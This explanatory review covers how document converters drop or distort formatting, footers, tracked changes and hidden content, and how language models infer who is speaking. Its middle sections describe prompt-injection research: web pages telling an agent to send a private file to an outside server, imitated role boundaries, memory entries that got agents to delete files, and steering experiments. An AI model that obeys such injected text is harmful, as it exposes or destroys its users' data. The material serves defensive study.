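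PDFs lose formatting in a similar way when they are converted. A PDF stores highlighting only as a coloured rectangle drawn behind the letters, which a converter has to recognise from its position. In 126 formatting checks from ParseBench, a public benchmark, plain extraction found the text in 107 cases and the formatting in none.

### Telling the model what red means

A tag with the colour code for red preserves the cue, but the model still has to infer what the colour means. The team's parser therefore adds a role label: "critical warning" for red text or a red highlight, "warning" for any other visible highlight, and "deprecated" for struck-out text. To measure the labels' effect, the researchers compared two versions with the same words and colour tags, only one of which had the role labels.

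Results from exploratory runs were unstable, so the researchers preregistered this test, fixing the hypotheses, the number of runs and the statistics before they started. Across 79 documents, the labels raised average F1 by 0.085, with a confidence interval from 0.035 to 0.145 and a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

That result came from the second run. The first gave a gain of 0.084 and a p-value of 0.005, but the team then discovered that its parser had been putting colour tags on ordinary black text in tables. The team fixed this and repeated the test with the same plan. The gain barely changed, but the p-value rose about tenfold.

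The p-value could jump like this because the test counts only wins and losses, and the two versions tied on 62 of the 79 documents. Of the remaining 17, the labelled version won 13 and lost 4, compared with 15 and 2 in the first run. If one of those 13 wins had been a loss, the p-value would have been about 0.14. The gain was statistically significant in only three of the six models.

The comparison also favours the labels because they come from the same formatting as the answer key, so "critical warning" nearly reveals which requirements the key counts. In a real office, red may mark an unfinished passage or a question for the lawyers, and a wrong label could do more harm than an unexplained colour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that departments use the same formatting for different purposes, and they left out mappings they considered less reliable, such as green for a status marker. Other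 research suggests that emphasis can attract a model's attention without making its answers more accurate.

### Finding a mark and acting on it

People rarely ask an office agent to pick out the marked items, as this test did. They ask whether the company will pay for a taxi or what to do about a chemical spill, and a rule in black type binds them as much as one in red. A requirement the author never flagged is still part of the policy, so an agent may be right to act on it, though Zhao and colleagues argue that false positives are dangerous because they may lead an agent to do so. Losing the colour is more likely to do harm when the agent has to choose between requirements, such as when it reduces a forty-page policy to five points. The study did not include tasks like that, so it doesn't show how often a lost mark changes a decision.

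The researchers were also comparing their own parser with other people's, and they had improved theirs using measurements from the same files. At first it labelled only yellow highlights. They added cyan and light grey after seeing that document authors often used them, and they report that this correction affected their results more than any other.

The score for docx2python is more persuasive, because an unrelated tool recovered most of the difference by keeping the formatting. It also contradicts the paper's statement that all converters lose this information. In a further test on 68 documents, the team put the output of three parsers through identical processing. With each parser, between 61% and 67% of the marked requirements were still present in the final text, but F1 was 0.503 with the team's parser, 0.258 with docx2python and 0.084 with Docling. The parsers differed in whether their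 output still showed which words the author had marked.

### Text outside the main body

The text of footnotes, headers and tracked changes can disappear in conversion because of the way Word saves a file. A .docx file is a ZIP archive of separate documents called parts. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the contents of a typical file. The main text is in a part named document.xml. Footnotes, comments, headers and footers have their own parts, and other files record how everything fits together. Word assembles the parts before it displays the page, but a simple converter reads only document.xml.

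Although Zhao and colleagues were studying lost information, their own parser ignored headers, footers and footnotes until they ran it on a Microsoft benchmark and it scored zero on the questions about them. Adding the missing parts and a few other kinds of content raised its overall score from 0.853 to 0.959. In 2.6% of the policy files, the only coloured or highlighted text was outside the main body, for example a red "DRAFT" in a header.

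*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* found footers with text in 56% of 1,000 real Word documents, headers in 24%, footnotes in 13% and text boxes in 12%. Two of the six Word extractors it examined, python-docx and unstructured, drop all four.

The same paper tested what happens when such a part goes missing. A pump manual gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. Three current models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, answered a question about the limit from text in which the extractor had dropped the footer. In all ten trials, each model replied that the document did not state a limit. When the limit was in the main body, the same models answered the same question correctly every time. The experiment does not show whether a model would have given the footer its proper weight if the extractor had kept it but not labeled it.

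Tracked changes are harder still, because Word keeps the old and new wording in the same paragraph. In this invented example, an editor has changed a deadline from 48 hours to 24:

```xml
<w:p>
  <w:r><w:t>Report spills within </w:t></w:r>
  <w:del><w:r><w:delText>48</w:delText></w:r></w:del>
  <w:ins><w:r><w:t>24</w:t></w:r></w:ins>
  <w:r><w:t> hours.</w:t></w:r>
</w:p>
```

Word calls each stretch of uniformly formatted text a run, shown here as "w:r". Both numbers sit one level deeper than the rest of the sentence, inside the elements for deleted and inserted text. A converter that collects only the runs directly under the paragraph produces "Report spills within hours", with no deadline. Zhao and colleagues examined 28 recorded revisions and found that the plain-text version lost the value entirely in 16 and gave only the outdated value in 3. They consider the sample too small to support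 a claim about accuracy.

Some converters let the developer decide how to handle tracked changes. Pandoc, a widely used document converter, accepts all insertions and deletions and ignores comments by default, according to the *Reader options* section of its manual. In the example, this gives 24 hours. The result is readable, but it presents a change as settled when a colleague may only have proposed it. Another setting keeps both wordings, the comments, and the author and time of each change. An agent would need that record to tell the approved policy from somebody's suggestion.

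Finished products vary widely in how well they handle these parts. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three chat products questions about Word files in April and May. On footers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 80%, GPT-5.5 Thinking 36% and Gemini 3.1 Pro zero. On fonts, Claude again scored above 80%, while the other two scored 17% and 14%. GPT-5.5 scored 89% on footnotes, so a product can handle one part of a file and miss another. Some of these categories contained only a handful of questions, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the best scores show that the loss is avoidable, because the information is in the file.

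### When the screen and the extracted text disagree

An office program and an extractor can also give different values for the same cell. Excel lets people display figures in thousands, so a cell that stores 1,000,000 may show $1,000. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* tested seven extractors on such a cell, and only Apache Tika returned the displayed figure. In 7% of 917 real spreadsheets, at least one displayed value differed materially from the stored one, usually because of scaling like this.

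The paper treats the mismatch as something an attacker could exploit, but an honest accountant can also produce it. Given the stored figure and asked about an invoice's total, all three models answered 1,000,000 in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 also checked the total against the individual items, which added up because the extractor had left them unscaled too.

Sometimes the stored figure is the right one to use. If a cell displays $1,000 under a column heading that reads "in thousands", the amount is a million dollars, and the extractor correctly supplies 1,000,000. But a model that also reads the heading might multiply that by a thousand and report a billion. To avoid this, the model would need an indication of whether the figure is the stored or the displayed one, and the extractors give it only the number.

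Presentations have a similar ordering problem. PowerPoint stores the position of each text box but no reading order, so the order of the extracted text depends on the extractor. On a test slide with four boxes, four of the five extractors returned them in an order that no reader would follow.

Liu and colleagues systematically searched the Office file specification for such conflicts and confirmed 21 ways in which a valid file can show one thing in Microsoft Office and yield another when a program extracts its text. For example, a spreadsheet cell stores both a formula and its last calculated result. Excel recalculates when it opens the file, while an extractor without a formula engine repeats the stored result, even if it is out of date. Whereas extraction loses colours that Office displays, in most of these cases it brings out content that Office does not display.

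All 13 extraction tools the researchers tested returned the undisplayed content in at least one of the 21 cases. The researchers then built 210 documents from excerpts of financial reports and submitted them to four commercial interfaces that accept Office files. The models presented the undisplayed content as fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the interface. They never presented that content as fact in 840 trials on matching documents without the conflict between displayed and undisplayed content, so they weren't inventing it.

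Those percentages do not apply to everyday files, because the researchers built a conflict into every test document and gave each of the 21 types equal weight. Of the 4,263 ordinary documents sampled, 17.5% contained at least one of the underlying structures. Most of these were routine features such as image descriptions and hidden columns. Six of the 21 types never appeared, and ten more appeared in under 2% of files. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) reports comparable gaps in PDFs and sorts them into 25 types.

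The software that reads the file seems to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of different strength, all using the same document tools, reported content that isn't displayed in the same 16 of the 21 cases. Upgrading a tool can also change the result. Pandoc 3.8.3 left out a text box positioned off the page, but version 3.10 included it.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* tested eight products in October 2026 with files built to mislead. Claude's chat assistant adopted the false reading in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts, while the coding agents that relied on a standard extraction did much worse. In the document application Notion, two of the four models tested used only the extracted text and were wrong in every trial. A third, Grok 4.6, also had a vision model look at the rendered document and never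 adopted the false reading.

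## How a model infers who is speaking

Once the model receives the converted page, it has to work out whose words it is reading. Role tags and training are meant to let it identify who is giving a command, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that models also judge who is speaking by how a text is worded, and that the wording can outweigh the tag.

### A trained ranking of sources

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", a fixed ranking of sources that a model learns to apply when instructions conflict. It ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The team trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the ranking to five levels.

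Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write OpenAI's current rule in terms of sets. *B*₀ contains every possible response, and *C*₁ to *C*₄ contain the responses that satisfy the system, the developer, the user and the tools respectively. The model works down the ranking:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model obeys a lower-ranked instruction only when doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. Taken literally, this rule gives web pages too much power. If the user asks the agent to order a filter without naming a shop, a comment on a web page telling AI assistants to order from a particular shop doesn't contradict the request, so the rule would let the agent comply. OpenAI's Model Spec prevents this by giving tool messages no authority.

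Models learn a similar ranking from ordinary training data. In chat logs and records of agents at work, the assistant nearly always follows the system message and the user's requests. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn from these examples to trust the system message and the user more than tool output, even when nobody designed the data for that purpose.

Models vary widely in how firmly they hold to the ranking. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They checked whether models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system message than when both instructions were in the user's message. Moving an instruction to the system message made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, and two other models showed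 smaller gains. The same change made two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B 15 to 29 points less likely to follow the instruction. The last two models barely responded.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran a larger test in *Position, Role or Label?*, scoring 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When a line from the user conflicted with a line from a tool, 53% to 79% of the replies that followed either line followed the user's, in most of the model settings tested. If the models strictly ranked users above tools, that figure would be close to 100%. But the tool was reading a configuration file, which people often want an agent to respect, so following the tool's line wasn't necessarily a mistake.

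### What a role probe measures

When a model disobeys the ranking, it may recognise web text as web text and follow it anyway, or it may mistake the text for something the user said. Behaviour alone cannot show which happened, so Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the models' internals in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

At each layer of a language model, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, known as its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers and guesses some property of the token. "Linear" means that it only adds them up with different weights, so it can pick out information the model already holds in a simple form but can't do much reasoning of its own. For a token with activations *h*, a probe for roles gives

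P(role *r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

where *w*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are the weights learned for role *r* and the sum covers all the roles. Ye and colleagues used five: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its visible answer.

In real conversations, text under a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognise questions and requests. Ye and colleagues therefore trained their probe on ordinary web text, with each passage wrapped in all five tags in turn. Since the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tag itself changed the activations. "Userness" is the probability that this probe assigns to the user role. A command with 90% Userness has activations that, by the probe's measure, closely resemble those of text inside a user tag.

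The team then tried the probes on real dialogue. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% on the probe's measure of private reasoning. It scored 83% with every tag removed and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags. The probe had learned only about tags but was responding to style, which suggests that the model represents the two in much the same way.

In a test closer to an agent reading a web page, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool tags. Userness stayed between 79% and 88% in three of the four models and was about 76% in the fourth, whereas it would have fallen to almost zero if it depended only on the tags. The first three models had scored 88% to nearly 100% with the correct user tag, so changing the tag lowered their scores by only 3 to 12 points.

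The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog entry with the same title as the paper, took its findings to confirm that models can't separate privileged text from untrusted text. Probes on four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters aren't enough to establish this.

### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether an agent that misreads the source of a command still refuses it. They asked the agent to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and changed the text around it across 212 templates, some of which stated that the command came from the user. They measured the Userness of the command alone, before the agent had written anything. Over 1,000 trials, the attack success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest. Templates that named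 the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Among templates that declared the same source, attacks still succeeded more often when Userness was higher.

Style had a large effect in a different experiment, which used harmful requests in a chat instead of web pages. The attack text imitated a model's private reasoning. When another model reworded the text to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate dropped from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, with absurd justifications succeeding 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. The drop to 10% does not carry over directly to a comment that sounds like a user, because the attack text imitated the model's own reasoning and because rewording changes many features of a text at once.

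Agents can also obey text that makes no claim to authority. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, placed file-deletion requests in an agent's stored memory, under a system prompt that did not forbid deletion. All ten tested services deleted files in response to a casual request that gave only a reason. The models may have mistaken the request for the user's, or they may have been willing to act on whatever they found in memory. These failures largely disappeared when the system prompt prohibited deletion.

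### Whether the confusion is the cause

Userness predicts obedience, but the cause might be something else that changes with it. In *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, Mogford repeated the main experiments on one model with 16 prompts and got results in the same direction. Mogford then tried steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the model's activations as it runs. This changes only how the model represents the text internally, not the text itself.

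Pushing the activations toward or away from "private reasoning" hardly affected whether attacks succeeded. This could mean that the probe measures a by-product, but the method may have been too weak, since a direction built specifically to change compliance hardly worked either. Swapping in activations from the reworded text cut success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it as much. Mogford left open whether what the probe measures causes attacks to succeed, but noted two reasons for doubt. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded texts lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the probe stopped predicting success once style was held constant.

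Charles Ye replied that the agent trials already support a causal reading. The command never changed, the team measured Userness before the agent acted, and any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real tags and declared sources and also cause the agent to obey. Ye argued that such a factor would be the perceived role or a part of it. This argument assumes that a declaration can influence the agent only by changing the perceived role. But a sentence claiming the user's approval might lead the model to comply even if the model correctly identifies the sentence as web page text. Ye conceded that the rewording experiment is harder to defend against other explanations.

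A later experiment gives the causal reading better support. *steering role confusion*, a post from a July 2026 training programme, measured how a model's activations for the same command changed when the preceding text said it came from the user rather than from a tool. Adding this difference to the activations for a tool-labelled command raised the attack success rate from near 0% to near 80%. Subtracting it from those for a user-labelled command reduced the rate to almost nothing. The post tested only one model, gpt-oss-20b, with 50 trials at each steering strength. It also plotted a random direction for comparison, which was necessary because *Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 workshop paper, had found that even random steering could make models more compliant.

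The choice of direction may explain why this attempt worked and Mogford's did not. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that steering with the direction that best separated system-following from user-following replies raised compliance with the system message from 13% to only 16%, while averaging four other probes raised it to 53%. A probe can therefore identify a property accurately without finding the direction the model uses to act on it. A probe can also be accurate because it detects formatting, as Leong's mostly did. Those probes identified the source of a text 97.5% to 100% of the time, but they did almost as well before the model's first layer had processed anything, and they fell to chance once Leong removed the role markers.

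### Imitated boundaries

Models also have to work out where one message ends and the next begins. Developers mark these boundaries with special tokens that only the application can insert. If a web page contains the same characters, the software breaks them into ordinary tokens, so the model receives different input. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that a network of just two layers could distinguish a real boundary from an imitation. However, all the models tested in the paper could mistake an imitation for a real boundary.

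In their main test, Edelman and colleagues compared how often a model carried out a task when the user asked for it and when the request sat in a tool's output behind an imitated boundary. Claude Opus 5 did so 28.6% of the time for the user and 29.7% for the imitation, and GPT-5.4 did so 49.8% and 47.8% of the time. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. In a simpler set of office and household tasks, the imitation succeeded more than 95% of the time with every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%. The tests let any characters reach the model. A careful tool would filter some out, so deployed products may do better.

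They also separated the two kinds of cue by asking models whether a given snippet had come from a tool. In one version, the wording was misleading but there were no false boundaries. In the other, imitated boundaries surrounded random web text whose wording didn't suggest any particular speaker. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made mistakes with misleading wording, but it did with imitated boundaries.

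The researchers created the misleading wording by joining several messages from real conversations into one. Honest pages contain similar text, such as a help forum post that reproduces somebody's chat with an assistant. Edelman and colleagues did not test such pages, but a converter that removed the frame around a quoted chat would produce much the same input.

The code of a web page can also contain imitated boundaries. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) studies models that judge whether a site is fraudulent, and lists false closing marks among the ways a site can make its own text look like higher-ranking instructions. Script code and HTML comments can both hold such marks, so whether the model sees them depends partly on the converter.

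### How far this bears on page layout

Role tags are a kind of layout, inserted into the model's input to show where each speaker starts. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes research on role confusion, which concludes that "role tags were a formatting trick that became the security architecture".

Ye and colleagues tested wording, position and explicit statements of source. They did not test headings, sidebars, footnote marks or comment boxes, so any conclusion about page layout is an inference. If the model relies on wording to infer who is speaking, it should be most likely to mistake a comment phrased as a request for the user's own when the converter has removed the commenter's name and the box. But the same results could support the opposite prediction, that removing an "aside" tag would change nothing, because a model that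 gives little weight to role tags, which appeared throughout its training, may give even less to an "aside" tag.

If stating plainly that text comes from the user raises its Userness, a converter might lower the Userness of the hiker's words by writing "reader comment" before them. Nobody has tested this on ordinary pages, and the hiker could also write a false label.

Order is the layout cue with the most direct evidence. Laddha and colleagues changed the order of two conflicting instructions without changing their text. When both were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the figure was only 23% to 63%. A converted web page is a single message, and the order of its text depends on the page's code and the converter, not on what a reader sees first. Changing the converter might therefore change which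 instruction a model follows. However, the study tested one-line instructions in user messages, where the model was supposed to follow at least one of them, whereas an agent should normally follow neither if they appear on a web page.

Ye and colleagues also found that the probe measured text as less like a system message the later it came in the input, and inserting real system tags made no difference. This may help explain why long system prompts become less effective.

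*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a priority number to any stretch of text, so that developers can mark several levels of authority within a single message. In principle, a converter could use this to rank a comment below the article around it. Laddha and colleagues tested numbered priorities and found that no model kept even two levels in order in at least 95% of its usable replies. Qwen3.5-27B came fairly close when it reasoned first, respecting the numbers in 87% of usable replies. It sometimes followed neither instruction, but when it followed one of the two, it respected the numbers 98.5% of the time.

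### Training models to separate instructions from data

More and better training helps. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. They gave it simple rules from a high-ranking source, such as keeping a PIN secret, and had a second model write lower-ranking messages designed to make it break them. The second model could test and revise its messages, so the attacks grew harder as the trained model improved. An ordinary program, rather than another model, checked each response. Some tasks penalized needless refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing whenever a password appeared.

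Average performance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people adapted their attacks as they went, the model resisted 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. The remaining 12% may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The model also improved on false system messages, which it had not met in training. These gains came with modest declines in its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat, from 71% to 66%, and in a measure of user preference, from 46% to 40%.

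*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes another way to produce training examples. It runs each of two incompatible text-processing instructions as a program, which gives an exact right answer and an exact wrong one.

However, training a model to resist one misleading cue may only shift its weakness to another. Edelman and colleagues trained a very small model in stages that imitated how chatbots are made. At first it identified speakers by their wording and ignored false boundaries. After training against misleading wording, it resisted that but began to accept false boundaries. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model that both kinds of cue had fooled completely. Training it against imitated boundaries gave no protection against misleading wording. Training it against misleading wording raised its accuracy to 36.2% on a few kinds of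 imitated boundary but did nothing for imitations of Qwen's own format. In both cases the model did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, so a benchmark that covered only that kind would have made the problem look solved.

Other researchers have changed the model's design so that the application marks each role in a way the words of a page cannot imitate. Some add a numerical signal for the role to every token, some leave gaps in the position numbers between messages, and some feed each role through a separate stream. These designs have made models more resistant to injection, but according to Edelman and colleagues, nobody tested them on imitated boundaries. A model may also fail to rely on the marking, since Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to separate roles may instead learn a shortcut, such as trusting whatever comes near the start of the input.

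A model can also be corrected while it runs. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, find the parts of the network where lower-ranking text is crowding out higher-ranking text, then strengthen the stored values for the higher-ranking text and weaken those for the lower-ranking text. On controlled conflicts between roles, this raised accuracy from under 18% to as much as 92% without retraining. The method requires access to the model's internals and a reliable record of which text ranks higher. An application has that record for whole messages but usually not for the parts of a web page.

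With the same internal access, an application can use role probes as an alarm. It knows that a page came from a tool, so it can raise a flag when the probe classifies part of the page as the user's words. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on entire conversations filled with random tokens, and these probes separated clean inputs from successful imitations almost perfectly and did better than detectors trained on realistic attacks. Asking the model who had said what also worked, but failed when the injected text included instructions on how to answer. The probes cannot catch a command that the agent correctly recognises as web text but obeys anyway.

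Ye would still prefer training as the main fix but doubts that it will be easy. In comments posted under the name charlescye, Ye suggests that models pick up habits about roles from chat transcripts in their earliest training data, long before developers teach them a ranking, and that these habits may be hard to override with later training. Ye also suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models less willing to trust any role, including their own reasoning. Such a model might resist a stranger's comment but also second-guess the person who asked it to buy the filter.

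## How labels, emphasis and disclaimers change what a model believes

When two passages on a page disagree and neither contains an instruction, role tags don't help the model choose between them. It has to rely on their wording, their order and any labels that survived conversion. Conversion may remove a label, as it did the colours in the Word files, or the label may survive without affecting the answer.

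### An official header against a recent update

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google, two short texts that recommended different words. For example, one had the header "Official Guideline" and recommended Agile, while the other had the header "Team Update" and recommended Waterfall. Fitch then asked the model which word to use and measured the natural logarithm of the odds that it would choose one over the other. On this scale, 0 means even odds, 1 means about 2.7 to 1, and 2 means about 7.4 to 1.

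Models like some words better than others whatever the context, and many favour whichever text they read first. To separate these habits from the effect of the labels, Fitch ran each pair of words four times. The update recommended Waterfall in runs 1 and 2 and Agile in runs 3 and 4, and the guideline came first in runs 1 and 3. If *e* is the lean towards Waterfall in each run, then

framing = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃ − *e*₄) / 4

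position = (*e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃ + *e*₄) / 4

Any bias toward the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four runs, so it cancels out. A positive framing value means the model favored the update, and a negative position value means it favored the first text.

When both the headers and the sentences below them indicated each text's status, the framing effect was +1.054 and the position effect was −0.265. The model preferred the update to the text that cited official guidelines, at odds of about 2.9 to 1. That preference is sensible if the guideline is out of date, but it is not evidence that an official-looking header makes a text more persuasive.

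Fitch also replaced neutral headers such as "Document A" with the official and update headers while keeping the sentences neutral. With these headers, the model's preference for the first text fell by 0.315, from 0.884 to 0.569, when the two texts were identical apart from the recommended word. It fell by 0.153 when the texts had different wording, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.011 to 0.352, includes both no effect and a drop of 0.315. Both drops measure a change in the effect of reading order, not a shift towards the official document.

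In one of Fitch's comparisons, where the identical texts also repeated a set phrase before the answer, such headers increased the preference for the first text by 0.194, though that interval also included zero. Fitch nevertheless concludes that the headers always reduce the effect of reading order.

Fitch does not separate the effect of the headers from that of the sentences in the 1.054. The sentences seem to account for most of it, because framing never exceeded about 0.16 in the paper's conditions with neutral sentences. If the headers in those conditions followed the same roles, a header alone hardly changed which document won.

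The study used 13 pairs of project-management nouns, such as Scrum and Kanban or Chart and Graph. Fitch began with 15 pairs but dropped one because its words had different numbers of tokens and another because it failed a bias check. To calculate the confidence intervals, Fitch repeated the same step 9,999 times, drawing 13 pairs at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and averaging their results. The intervals therefore show how much a result depends on the choice of pairs. In the condition with the strongest effect, the results for all 13 pairs favoured the first text, so the direction of that effect is fairly reliable for this model and this question. Thirteen pairs are too few to distinguish an effect of 0.15 from zero. They also can't show what another model would do, or what Gemma would do with a full-length page.

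### Named sources and repeated claims

Research on what language models find convincing began with the content of a text. Wan and colleagues (2024) studied relevance and style, and Fitch summarises their result as models largely ignoring an authoritative style. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied the effect of the name attached to the text. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event that differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The source names were also fictional, so the models could not rely on what they remembered about a real newspaper.

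The measure was how much the probability of an answer changed when the tables gained source names:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Models also favored sources with higher circulation or more followers, while age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

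Repetition overturned this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government agency's once, all 13 models preferred the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single copy of the table shifted preferences by only 6 points, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Retraining a small Gemma model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

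Web pages often repeat text for design reasons. A magazine may repeat a striking sentence as a pull quote, and a forum reply may reproduce the post it answers. A person can tell from the box that this is the same statement, but flattening the page to plain text makes the copy look like a separate one. Whether pull quotes sway models in this way is untested. The 13 models tested also belong to older generations and had to answer without reasoning first.

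Labels can also affect whether a model corrects an error. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models challenged false statements less often when the user attributed them to a textbook rather than a friend.

In the test closest to a real web page, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) showed images of news pages to seven vision-language models, which read pictures as well as text, and had them rate the pages' credibility. It compared the effect of each cue with that of making the article well sourced or giving it warning signs, while keeping the facts the same. The outlet's brand and web domain could affect the ratings more than the content did. Cues from the author, from authority and from the page's format mostly had no significant effect, and only one of the seven models reacted to format. A model that sees the whole layout may therefore still judge a page mainly by the outlet's name.

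### Recognising a cue without using it

Researchers have to ask two separate questions to find out whether a model has missed a cue or ignored it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) did this in *What Counts as Evidence?* with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models. In one test, two observers contradicted each other. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim had better support. They then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved. A model that relied entirely on the records would change its answer every time, a shift of 100 points.

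| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the exchange (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models could tell which observer was more reliable, so the differences in the last column reflect how much each model used that information. Some models relied on other evidence. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70 points depending on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single shared one. Others responded to details with no bearing on the truth, and changing the order of the reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

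Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the relevant facts in prose raised the shift from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts in a structured record did not reliably increase it further. Adding a rule for how to weigh the evidence raised the shift to about 65 points in both models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the shift never exceeded 0.6 points. For a page converter, this suggests that repeating a caveat where it matters and telling the model what to do with it may help more than neat structure, though the experiment used constructed scenarios rather than web pages.

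Presenting a claim with statistics can also make a model trust it more, even when the model is able to recognize that the statistics are flawed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources offered conflicting estimates. One source sometimes reported impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. Within the chat, however, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight.

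The 74% covers three subject areas, and in one of them the models rarely found the flaw even in isolation, so they failed partly because they couldn't spot it. Prompting the models with general advice to think critically changed little. A checklist naming the exact errors made several models trust valid statistics less, not only impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. Their figures suggest that GPT-5.4 was more selective. The checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and of valid ones by only 0.04, on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the source in question.

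### Sponsored tags, endorsements and position

Online shops label their listings in a few standard ways, so the labels are easy to vary at random. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models of the time to pick a good product for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, changing the prices and ratings slightly, and assigning labels at random. Because the labels had no connection with quality, any difference in sales between labeled and unlabeled products came from the labels.

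They fitted a standard model of consumer choice, in which each feature has a coefficient β that multiplies a product's odds of selection by *e* to the power β. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the tags had these effects:

| Agent's model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

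The agents were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as adverts and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. A seller could have more than doubled the price of an endorsed product without losing sales when the agent was Gemini. A low-stock warning had little effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to choose the product. These responses are not necessarily mistakes, since a real shop's endorsement may reflect sales or returns that the agent can't see.

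The results also allow a rough estimate of the effect of losing a label. If a converter dropped the word "Sponsored", the advertised product would gain about one or two percentage points. If it dropped "Overall Pick", the endorsed product could lose 10 to 33. Agents mistaking adverts for ordinary listings may therefore be a smaller problem than agents missing endorsements, at least for tags on product listings. The experiment did not include adverts written as articles, which are a different case.

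Position mattered about as much as endorsement for Claude and GPT-4.1. Every model favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the right-hand side. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. An instruction to ignore position did little to change this.

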